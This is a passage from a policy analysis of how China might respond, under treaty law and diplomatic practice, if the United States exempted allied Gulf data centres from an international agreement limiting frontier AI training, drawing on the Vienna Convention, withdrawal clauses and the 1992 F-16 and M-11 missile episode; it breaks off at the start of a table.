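This access is now shrinking. In November, before Washington's new rule on remote access, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) argues that the rule's threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia that it was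 temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Graylin's observations date from July, so Chinese companies may already depend less on rented chips than they did then, though not by choice.

### When Beijing would prefer loose enforcement

Under AI limits, Chinese companies could not lawfully use rented chips for frontier training, but they could still use them to serve customers and for supervised runs below 10^24 FLOP. A company that had kept its foreign contracts could also return to large training runs quickly if the agreement collapsed. If nobody inspected the foreign site, a Chinese laboratory could cheat there too, and Beijing could say that the chips were outside its territory, much as Washington might about an American company's servers in the Gulf.

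Let G be the value of all this to China. Beijing would prefer a tolerated buildout to a strictly policed one if G exceeds the added expected loss, which is the increase in p multiplied by L. With L still at 300, each percentage point on p adds 3 to China's expected loss. Suppose that G is 20 and that strict policing would keep p at 0.05. If loose enforcement raised p to 0.10, the expected loss would rise by 15 and China would prefer loose enforcement. If it raised p to 0.15, the expected loss would rise by 30 and China would prefer strict policing. In both cases China would still comply with the agreement, so others could not tell from its negotiating demands whether it was about to leave.

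Which case applies probably depends on who rents the data centre. Beijing has most to gain from loose enforcement where a local operator rents to anyone, American frontier laboratories are absent, and China's own chips are still well behind. A data centre in Malaysia with Chinese customers fits that description better than the Abu Dhabi cluster, where OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. Beijing would also place less value on G if Washington could cut off Chinese companies' access at any time, as the November rule showed it can.

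Strict policing would also have a drawback for China, because inspectors looking for a secret American project would see what Chinese tenants were running. That gives Beijing a reason to complain about Gulf data centres in public but do little to have them inspected, as long as its companies can use them. Once Washington shuts Chinese customers out, G falls towards zero and Beijing no longer has that reason. The export rules that keep Chinese companies off Emirati chips may be sensible for other purposes, but they would make an exemption for those chips harder for China to accept. A site open to American laboratories but closed to Chinese ones would expose Beijing to all of the risk without any benefit, and the UAE's list of approved buyers, combined with the November rule, already comes close to creating that situation.

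## When treaty law would let China suspend or withdraw

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may lawfully stop complying with a treaty only as the treaty's own terms allow or on one of a short list of general grounds. An allied exemption might give China two of those grounds: a breach by another party and a fundamental change of circumstances.

### Breach by another party

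Under Article 60 of the Convention, a state may respond only to a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without a legal basis or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". In an AI agreement, the ban on large training runs would clearly be essential. So would inspection, because without it no government could know whether the others were obeying the ban. Submitting a chip register a week late would probably not be a material breach. The definition depends on how important the provision is, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough. A standard American restatement of the law from 1987 requires a significant violation, so Washington could argue that an allied training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP gave China no right to respond.

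China's options after a breach would depend on how many states had joined the agreement. If the only parties were the United States and China, a material breach by one would let the other end the agreement or suspend all or part of it.

China's options are narrower if the agreement has more parties. Suppose France had joined and then trained a model far above the limit. The other members could suspend or terminate the agreement, for France alone or for everyone, but only if they all agreed, so the United States could block it. A member that the breach "specially affected" could suspend the agreement between itself and France. That would not help China much, because a Chinese model above the limit would affect every member, not just France.

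Another rule in Article 60 deals with this problem by letting any innocent party suspend the treaty with respect to itself, and so towards everyone, if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Arms control is the standard example. Each state gives up weapons because its rivals do the same, so if one rearms, continuing to comply makes all the others less safe. A treaty on diplomats' visas is different, since a state can refuse visas to the offender's diplomats while still granting them to everyone else's. An AI agreement would almost certainly resemble arms control. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the members formally recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten all of them.

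This rule lets China suspend the agreement but not end it. During a suspension, a state must avoid acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. This duty is awkward to apply to AI, because China could resume registering its chips after a suspension but could not undo a training run. Other members could argue that a huge training run was unlawful even while the training limit was suspended. China's lawyers would reply that a suspension is of little use if it does not release China from the main limit.

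### Which rules bind Beijing and Washington

China joined the Convention in September 1997, according to the United Nations' list of parties, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. The State Department nevertheless considers "many of the provisions" to be customary law, according to the American Society of International Law's handbook for judges, *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). Customary rules bind even states that have signed no treaty, because states generally follow them as law. The International Court of Justice has also treated much of Articles 60 and 62 as custom, so the United States could dispute the details but would struggle to reject the basic rules. Custom would also matter for the UAE, Israel and France, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* does not list as parties,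 though it does list Saudi Arabia.

A state that wants to suspend a treaty under the Convention must notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one within 12 months, Article 66 lets any party to the dispute start conciliation. But China opted out of Article 66 when it joined the Convention, and the United States never accepted the article. Unless the AI agreement set up its own tribunal, no outside body would automatically have the authority to decide who was right.

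China could also suspend or withdraw before giving the notification, because a state that skipped it may still invoke the breach when others accuse it of violating the treaty.

### Whose breach an exemption would be

If China had signed a treaty containing an exemption, a partner that used the exemption would not be in breach. If the text allowed a Gulf state 35,000 chips, China would have no grounds for complaint until the partner exceeded that number, and even then it could lose its claim by waiting. Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke a breach or a change of circumstances if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty remains in force, or acts as though it does. If the partner installed 100,000 chips and China went on exchanging registers for two years without protest, the United States could argue that China had acquiesced. China would therefore want to object promptly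 and in writing. Argentina and Belarus have declared that the part of this rule about conduct does not bind them, but China has not.

Washington could not validly exempt another member through a private deal. Unless a treaty provides for such deals, the Convention lets some members modify the treaty among themselves only if the treaty does not prohibit this, the other members' rights are unaffected and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose. An American agreement with France to ignore the training limit would fail that test. If Washington had secretly promised France such a deal before China signed, China might argue that fraud had induced it to join, which would invalidate its consent.

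If an allied member broke the limits, only that ally would be in breach. China could still have a strong case for suspending the limits, because a material breach by any party is enough under the arms-control rule. A large forbidden training run in France could entitle China to suspend the limits towards everyone, including the United States, even if the United States had complied fully.

The United States would share responsibility if it had knowingly helped, for example by sending engineers. Under the customary rules on state responsibility, which UN lawyers codified in 2001, a state is responsible for knowingly assisting another's unlawful act if the act would also have been unlawful for the assisting state. Failing to report an oversized training run could also be a breach, because Scher and colleagues' draft requires a member that discovers one to report it to the technical body. Blocking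 an inspection is harder to challenge, because the draft lets each member of the Executive Council withhold consent for any reason. China could argue only that persistent obstruction violated the general duty to perform treaties in good faith.

If the UAE never joined, the rule on assistance would not apply to the United States, because there would be no unlawful act to assist. China would have to show that Washington had broken a duty of its own. The draft contains two that might apply:

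- Members may not supply chips to non-members without the technical body's authorisation. An unauthorised shipment of 100,000 Nvidia chips to Abu Dhabi would probably be a material breach. If the technical body had authorised the shipment, China would have passed up its chance to veto it and would have little to complain about.
- Members may not assist prohibited research, including by funding or supervising it. This could cover American help for a laboratory whose chips had arrived before the agreement took effect, although the earlier delivery itself would be lawful.

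China's case over uncounted American compute abroad depends on what "jurisdiction" means. By default, a treaty binds a state throughout its own territory, which would not include a data centre in the Gulf. But governments also regulate their companies abroad, and jurisdiction can include that power. China's best argument is that the draft's first article obliges members to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions", and the word "jurisdictions" would be redundant if it meant only territory. The United States could reply that the rules on chip clusters involve physical inspections, which only the host government can guarantee.

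The parties' later conduct could settle the question, because the Convention treats consistent practice as evidence of what they agreed a term means. If China accepted American registers that omitted Gulf servers for several years, it would have difficulty demanding later that those servers be included. China might not want the broader reading, since it would also cover servers that Chinese companies operate in Malaysia.

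### Changed circumstances and countermeasures

Under Article 62, a state may suspend or leave a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that such a change might occur if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A Gulf state that hosted an American laboratory could fit that description.

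China would still have trouble with the other conditions. Rules on selling chips to non-members would be good evidence that the agreement's negotiators foresaw the danger. If they restricted research because algorithms might improve, they would have foreseen that too. And China's main obligation, to stay below 10^24 FLOP, would be unchanged, even if obeying it had become more dangerous. The International Court of Justice has interpreted the rule strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on dams along the Danube, although Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge.

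Countermeasures are a separate option and do not require a material breach. A state wronged by another may temporarily withhold its own performance to make the offender comply. It must normally ask the offender to stop first, and it may act only against the state responsible. The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's abandonment of the project by diverting most of the river, which the court found disproportionate.

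If the United States wrongly left a Gulf data centre off its register, China could probably withhold information about comparable Chinese sites until Washington corrected the register. Responding with a frontier training run would be much harder to defend, because China could not reverse it and it would affect members that had done nothing wrong. China also could not take countermeasures against a non-member that had broken no obligation.

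### Withdrawing because of "extraordinary events"

A withdrawal clause avoids most of these arguments. Under Article X of the NPT, a member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain those events, but it does not have to prove a breach or get anyone's permission.

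The United States relied on a similar clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. President George W. Bush's main complaint was that the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", not that Russia had cheated. China could cite this as a precedent for leaving an AI agreement over a non-member's actions.

Other states may still dispute a withdrawal. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 but reversed its decision before the notice expired. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Finke notes that many NPT members do not recognise the withdrawal. Iranian legislators have since proposed using the treaty's withdrawal clause.

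Notice periods vary widely. Finke's survey gives six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three, which is the figure used here.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Must the state cite extraordinary events? | States that have used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No | Japan |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Yes | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Yes | United States |
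| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Yes | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 1 year | No | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Yes | None |
| Finke's recommendation for AI | 4 months | Yes | – |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | Yes | – |

Finke bases the four-month withdrawal period on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. In the paper's scenario, a state outside the agreement that has been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins construction. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one frontier data centre took only about four. A four-month period would be fairly short by historical standards. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements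 in an earlier study had shorter periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Without such a clause, China might have no right to withdraw. The Convention then permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and requires at least 12 months' notice.

Finke's reasoning fits an allied exemption less well, because the exempt data centre might already be running when China gave notice. On the earlier assumptions, a site with 35,000 Blackwell chips could perform about 3.3 × 10^26 operations in four months, slightly more than Nesov's figure for Claude Fable 5. In 12 months it could perform about 10^27. China would have to obey the limits during the notice period, so it would have reason to want a very short one. Finke acknowledges that good monitoring would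 change this, because members could then see a buildup coming or prevent it.

### What the draft agreement would allow

Scher and colleagues' draft includes a complaints procedure but gives members no right to suspend the agreement when another member breaks it. China could raise its concern with the ally, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that failed, China could go to the Executive Council. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the ally give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The United States could probably block such a finding. But the draft does not exclude general treaty law, so China could still rely on Article 60, although the United States might insist that China use the complaints procedure first.

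China would have more freedom to act against the exempt data centre than to exceed the limits itself. The draft permits sabotage and military strikes, which it calls "Protective Actions", as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence of forbidden AI development may take them against members or non-members, provided they are necessary and proportionate. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limit is aimed at superintelligence. China could therefore claim a right to sabotage a data centre in Abu Dhabi even though it had no right to do the same training itself. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but China could block a finding against itself. If the UAE had never joined, however, it would not have consented to these terms, and the UN Charter's restrictions on force would still protect it.

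Lawful withdrawal would be even less attractive. China could cite the exemption as an extraordinary event and give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to help the other members confirm that it would be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. It would also have to place all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Council, or make them permanently unusable. China would then have almost no compute of its own, even if it had left because an American partner had too much. It could still face Protective Actions if it resumed forbidden work. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They want exit to be difficult because one country's departure could restart the race.

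Suspension under the general law would let China keep its chips, so Beijing would probably prefer it. Russia did something similar in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. As Finke notes, Russia alleged that the United States was not complying. Washington called the suspension legally invalid. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and China could likewise stop admitting inspectors while keeping its training runs below 10^24 FLOP. That would be easier to defend as proportionate than a forbidden training run, and much easier to reverse.

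## What Chinese officials say about exclusive technology clubs

If China suspended AI limits, it would have to explain itself to other governments. Its officials could draw on the complaints they have made about exclusive American technology policies since at least 2022. Most of those complaints concern what the United States keeps from China. An allied exemption would raise a different grievance, about what the United States lets its allies do, so officials would have to change their argument somewhat.

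### How an American phrase became a Chinese accusation

"Small yard, high fence" began as an American argument for restricting exports of fewer items. In April 2010 the US defence secretary set out plans to reform export controls (Gates 2010, *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*). The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives the usual summary of the approach, "higher fences around fewer items", which meant concentrating enforcement on the most critical technologies.

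By 2018 American commentators were using the phrase in its present form and crediting it to Gates. The Star's *High walls are needed to protect American high tech* (2018) applied it to Chinese investment and argued that a clear standard would stop the United States from excluding more investment than necessary. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, recommended the approach to Congress in May 2019. Sacks wanted the government to aggressively protect a few vital technologies, and opposed blanket bans because American innovation depends partly on Chinese customers and researchers.

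The Biden administration adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" on 12 October 2022, days after it first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The president's national security adviser said that think tanks had discussed the idea for years and that "we are now implementing it" (Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The fence was meant to stop competitors from using "American and allied technologies" against the United States and its allies, so the allies were inside it from the start. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* points out that the policy also aimed to keep as large a lead over China as possible in key technologies. The two aims conflict, because any technology that helps China catch up becomes a candidate for control.

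The "yard" of restricted technologies did grow. In October 2024 Sullivan still insisted that it was small, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). Two months later, after another round of chip controls, an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) called the policy full of contradictions.

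When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he said that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue, according to the White House transcript (Biden and Xi (2024), in *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping*). A Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing places the remark under American "suppression" of China's trade and technology, and follows it with a warning against overstretching national security. Americans had used the phrase to reassure China that most trade would continue, but Xi objected to any such restrictions, however narrow.

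### Official statements on AI, 2022–2026

In November 2022 China's Foreign Ministry submitted a position paper on AI ethics in Geneva. Huang writes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that much of the paper could have come from an American organisation. The paper also denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The following July, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Huang takes this as a reference to the American chip controls.

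Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It said that all states, whatever their size or political system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also criticised technological monopolies and called for international rules to be made through the United Nations. The initiative proposed managing AI in tiers according to risk, so Beijing accepts that some AI systems need stricter rules than others.

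Beijing was much less willing to accept tiers of countries. When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said AI should not be "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". He accused Washington of dividing the world into tiers, giving access to countries close to it and setting barriers for the rest, and called for a "non-discriminatory" environment (Wang and Zhang (2025), in *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules*). The Commerce Ministry separately complained that the rule abused export controls and harmed companies everywhere, including American ones.

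Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (Dawn, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, 2025). He proposed an international body to keep AI from becoming "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises" (Thorbecke, *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*). In June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and repeated the ministry's call for equal and non-discriminatory treatment (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026).

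Xi spoke at the 2026 conference on 17 July and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others" (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries were left behind. The Associated Press called the remark about national security a "longstanding Chinese complaint" (Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

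A week earlier, Washington had let approved buyers in the UAE import AI chips without a licence. Xi did not mention this, but he promised an AI cooperation centre for the Arab League, to which the UAE belongs. His silence is weak evidence, because leaders seldom discuss another country's licensing rules in a keynote speech. But it fits the other statements, in which Chinese officials blame Washington and avoid criticising the partners that benefit. China is also courting many of those partners.

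### The November 2026 supply-chain pact

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, including chips, minerals and energy. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and Qatar and the UAE joined next, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

Ten member countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The list comes from the State Department, as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Reports that give the number as nine leave out the United States.

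The number of signatories may have risen since. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), citing the Financial Times, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week. But a Chinese state newspaper still counted nine partners on 24 November (Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026)). The figure of 35 countries refers to an earlier Pax Silica declaration in June, which was about AI opportunity (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)).

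The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies from theft and hostile acquisition, and to secure the ports, power networks and digital platforms that AI supply chains need. They also proposed five working groups. Guancha notes that they did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or any binding export restrictions on China. The declaration does not exempt anyone from AI limits, but its signatories include Israel and two Gulf states, which gives some idea of the countries Washington might want to exempt.

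A Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning the next day whether the pact would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. She replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that nobody should be "forming exclusive groupings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). On the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication. The Chinese wording that Guancha quotes, "closed and exclusive small circle" (封闭排他的小圈子), is blunter than the official English.

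The state-run Science and Technology Daily went further, writing that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". A second commentary in the paper, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the declaration's signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. Washington had already answered this kind of accusation when it launched Pax Silica, saying the initiative was "not about isolating others" (LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica With Allies*).

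### Which complaints fit an allied exemption

Phrases such as "exclusive small clubs" combine several complaints, and some fit an allied exemption much better than others.

| Complaint about the United States | Where Chinese officials made it | Would it fit an allied exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| It denies China chips and technology | Position paper, 2022; Lima, 2024 | Poorly, since the exemption itself would take nothing from China |
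| It builds blocs | Security Council, 2023; Mao Ning, November 2026 | Well for a group such as Pax Silica, less well for one country |
| It overuses national security | Lima, 2024; Xi, July 2026 | Only if Washington gave security reasons, as it did for the UAE's chips |
| It sets unequal rules | Governance Initiative, 2023; Guo Jiakun, January 2025 | Very well |

In nearly all the statements, officials protest the exclusion of China, or of developing countries including China. Guo came closest to protesting leniency toward allies when he objected to special access for America's friends. But he wanted Washington to remove the barriers for everyone else, and did not ask it to sell fewer chips to Britain or Japan.

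If the United States exempted its allies from AI limits, China would have to argue that it had accepted the limits on the understanding that others would too. It could not simply repeat that the United States was holding it back, because it would have agreed to the limits. The principle of non-discrimination already supports the argument against exemptions. Guo and Mao both used the term, and the 2023 initiative's reference to "equal rights" expresses the same principle.

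However, equal treatment could mean either making the ally comply or releasing China from the limits as well. A right to "develop and use AI" suggests release, and so does Beijing's habit of asking for more access. That reading would suit a government that wanted to defect, since it could claim the same exemption and start building. If China wanted the ally to stop, it would do better to cite Xi's objection to putting one country's security above that of others. It could say that an uninspected data centre in the Gulf made the United States and its partner safer at everyone else's expense.

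Washington could use China's own positions to answer some of its objections. China's 2023 initiative endorses tiers based on risk, so the United States could defend an exemption for a site that trained only medical models under inspection. That exemption would depend on what the site did, not on its owner's friendship with Washington.

Complaining about an exclusive club could also embarrass Beijing, because Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would initially give only the United States and China a veto. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with Mao's statement that AI is not the preserve of major powers.

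### What Beijing did after protesting

The clearest case of retaliation came on 14 January 2025, the day after Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule, when China put seven American companies on its unreliable entity list, which lets the government restrict their trade and investment. China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) presented this as a response to the rule, while acknowledging that it was smaller in scale. But the Commerce Ministry said it listed the companies over arms sales to Taiwan, so the connection is looser than the editorial implies. The editorial also expressed hope that the incoming Trump administration would cooperate on AI.

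DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, mentions "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures" aimed at frontier models in 2026, before Xi's speech.

Cases where China protested and still cooperated are easier to find. China and the United States held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, ten months after Zhang's speech to the Security Council and with the chip controls still in force. At the Lima meeting where Xi criticised high fences, he and Biden also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The AI talks of September 2026 went ahead despite Xi's Shanghai speech. Three days after Mao criticised the San Francisco Declaration, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI.

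Officials use the phrases about clubs and circles before both retaliation and cooperation, so the phrases are of very little use in predicting which will follow. More specific wording may be a better guide. In January 2025 Guo also promised "firm measures" to protect Chinese companies, whereas Mao made no such promise in November 2026. But the provocations also differed. The Diffusion Rule restricted trade directly, while the declaration was mostly a statement of principles, which gave Beijing less to retaliate against.

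Xi gave another possible warning sign in Lima when he raised China's "development rights". Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* noted that this was apparently the first time they had been raised at presidential level, and suggested that he might be setting ground rules for Trump. If Chinese officials called an allied exemption a violation of those rights and named a countermeasure, that would deserve more attention than another reference to small circles.

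None of these cases involved leaving an agreement that benefited China. Beijing risked little by listing seven companies, but giving up AI limits could start a race in which it was behind.

### Self-interest or principle

Many Western analysts think China talks about openness because it needs other countries' technology. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian security think tank, calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving". It quotes the law professor Henry Gao, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips and talent "because that is what it needs at this stage". The article also says Xi's complaint about national security is hard to accept from a government that has used trade, data and rare earths for strategic advantage.

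Critics also cite China's conduct. Huang points out that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, even though its own practices contradicted this. In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would put equality ahead of its political preferences. For example, she considers Beijing unlikely to support Taiwan, which is building a language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese data.

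The main evidence that Beijing is following a consistent principle is that it has objected to exclusive groups and claimed equal rights for several years, through two American administrations and several changes in chip policy. In July 2025, for example, Li gave his warning about an exclusive game even though Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China that month. China has also taken its position to the United Nations, where more than 140 countries supported its 2024 resolution on AI cooperation, according to Wang and Zhang.

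Gao's explanation also implies that Beijing should lose interest in openness as it catches up, but so far it has not. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, notes that Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in July 2026, when Chinese models were approaching the frontier. Schaefer still attributes this support to self-interest, since free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

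Both views can be partly right. Self-interest best explains which inequalities Beijing complains about, since nearly all of them hurt China. But a principle repeated to developing countries for years is also useful when China has a real grievance and hard to abandon when it does not. Costigan thinks China's promises of inclusion influence countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. Those governments could agree that an exemption for America's allies is unfair even if they doubt Beijing's sincerity.

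Rebecca Arcesati, also writing for DigiChina, mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models. If Beijing offered the best ones only to friendly governments, it could damage its own argument, because it would be sorting countries into tiers much as Guo accused Washington of doing.

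## When China has tied its own commitments to American conduct

China's past conduct is better evidence of how it might react to an allied exemption than official phrases about clubs and circles, which predict little. In four cases since 1992, Washington gave a partner something that Beijing considered improper, and China had a pledge, a set of rules or a negotiation that it could withhold in return. The partner was Taiwan twice, India once and Australia once. Diplomats call it linkage when a state makes its compliance depend on another's conduct, often on a different subject. China did this openly only over Taiwan.

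### The F-16 sale and missiles for Pakistan

In 1987 the United States and six allies published the Missile Technology Control Regime, guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines are not a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* explained in 1996 that Chinese missile exports had broken Chinese promises and American laws but had not violated any treaty.

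China complained of unfairness before it made any commitments. Medeiros (2002) describes its objections in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a history based partly on interviews with officials from both countries. China objected that it had no part in writing the guidelines, and that they restricted missiles, which it sold, but not strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers. It also objected that the United States supplied Trident nuclear missiles to Britain while opposing Chinese exports of far less capable missiles. The last objection was in effect a complaint about an allied exemption. In a 1991 interview, President Yang Shangkun quoted the proverb "Only magistrates are allowed to set fires."

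China accepted the guidelines despite objections of this kind, but it did so under pressure and on narrow terms. In June 1991 Washington imposed sanctions that blocked sales of fast computers to China and of satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets. That November Foreign Minister Qian Qichen told Secretary of State James Baker that China would follow the guidelines if the sanctions ended, and the United States lifted them early in 1992. Qian insisted on the wording "intends to observe" instead of "will observe". Baker later acknowledged that the promise clearly covered one Chinese missile, the M-9, but probably not the shorter-range M-11. China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just short of the 300-kilometre threshold, although the missile could fly further with a lighter warhead.

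For most of 1992 China seemed to be complying. It cancelled a contract to sell M-9s to Syria and did not act on another to supply M-11s to Pakistan.

Then, in September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. Beijing called this a direct violation of the joint communiqué of August 1982, in which Washington said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. The F-16 sale was far larger than earlier ones, and the aircraft were a generation ahead of Taiwan's ageing F-5Es and F-104s.

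Washington had some defence for the sale, since it read its 1982 promise as depending on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan and had told Taipei at the time that it had not agreed to a date for ending arms sales. Officials who supported the sale also pointed out that China had agreed in March 1992 to buy 24 advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia. But Medeiros thinks the election decided the matter. Bush was more than 20 points behind Bill Clinton, and he announced the sale at the Texas factory that built the aircraft, where the order saved about 6,000 jobs. He told Chinese leaders privately that the election was behind the sale and promised to make it up to them if re-elected.

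Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, later testified that China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan that November. China denied it. The State Department thought the intelligence proved only that Chinese organisations had transferred components. The public argument over whether Pakistan had received complete missiles lasted until 1999, when an American intelligence report stated that Pakistan had them.

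In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on ten Chinese organisations. A senior Chinese diplomat replied that the F-16 sale had violated the 1982 communiqué and that Beijing had been "left with no alternatives but to reconsider its commitment" to the missile guidelines. The formal reason for this threat was the new sanctions. China argued that the bargain no longer held because it had made its commitment in exchange for the removal of earlier sanctions. The F-16 sale was a further grievance, useful because it let Beijing accuse Washington of breaking its word first.

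### How Chinese officials connected the two sales

Chinese officials seldom explained in print why American fighter sales to Taiwan should affect Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. They were more direct in interviews and negotiations, and Medeiros identifies three arguments.

The broadest argument was that respect for security concerns had to be mutual. China would take American worries about missiles seriously when Washington took Chinese worries about Taiwan seriously. Chinese officials also argued that if the United States could interpret the 1982 communiqué liberally, China could do the same with its missile pledge. Some, particularly in the military, said that missiles helped Pakistan to balance India just as American weapons helped Taiwan to balance the mainland.

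The argument about interpretation would be the easiest for China to reuse under AI limits. A government that claims the same freedom of interpretation as its rival can remain in an agreement, deny that it has broken anything and still do more than the other side thought the agreement allowed. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves the word "jurisdiction" undefined, which would give both governments room to do this. The argument from mutual respect could justify almost any response to almost any offence, so other governments can infer very little from it about what China will do. The comparison of regional balances works only if China has a partner of its own to arm.

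It is harder to establish how far the F-16 sale caused the missile transfers. Medeiros thinks the transfers were probably retaliation, and the timing supports this because the contract with Pakistan had been dormant until the sale. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Washington had already found China transferring M-11 components to Pakistan in 1991, more than a year before Bush's announcement. State weapons makers also had to find their own income after Beijing cut military procurement in the 1980s, and one of them developed the M-11 to earn foreign currency. Chinese military leaders had close ties to Pakistan's and did not want to cancel contracts they had signed.

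So China already had reasons to send the missiles. The F-16 sale probably removed one reason for holding them back, the hope of better relations with Washington. It also weakened the officials who wanted restraint, because conservatives could say that compromise with the Americans had gained China nothing. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had staked his foreign policy on repairing relations with the United States after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the sale came two months before a Communist Party congress at which he needed support.

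### The price of Chinese concessions

China did not carry out its threat to abandon the missile guidelines. Over the next seven years it tightened its promises on three main occasions, each time in exchange for something.

| Year | What China promised | What Washington gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
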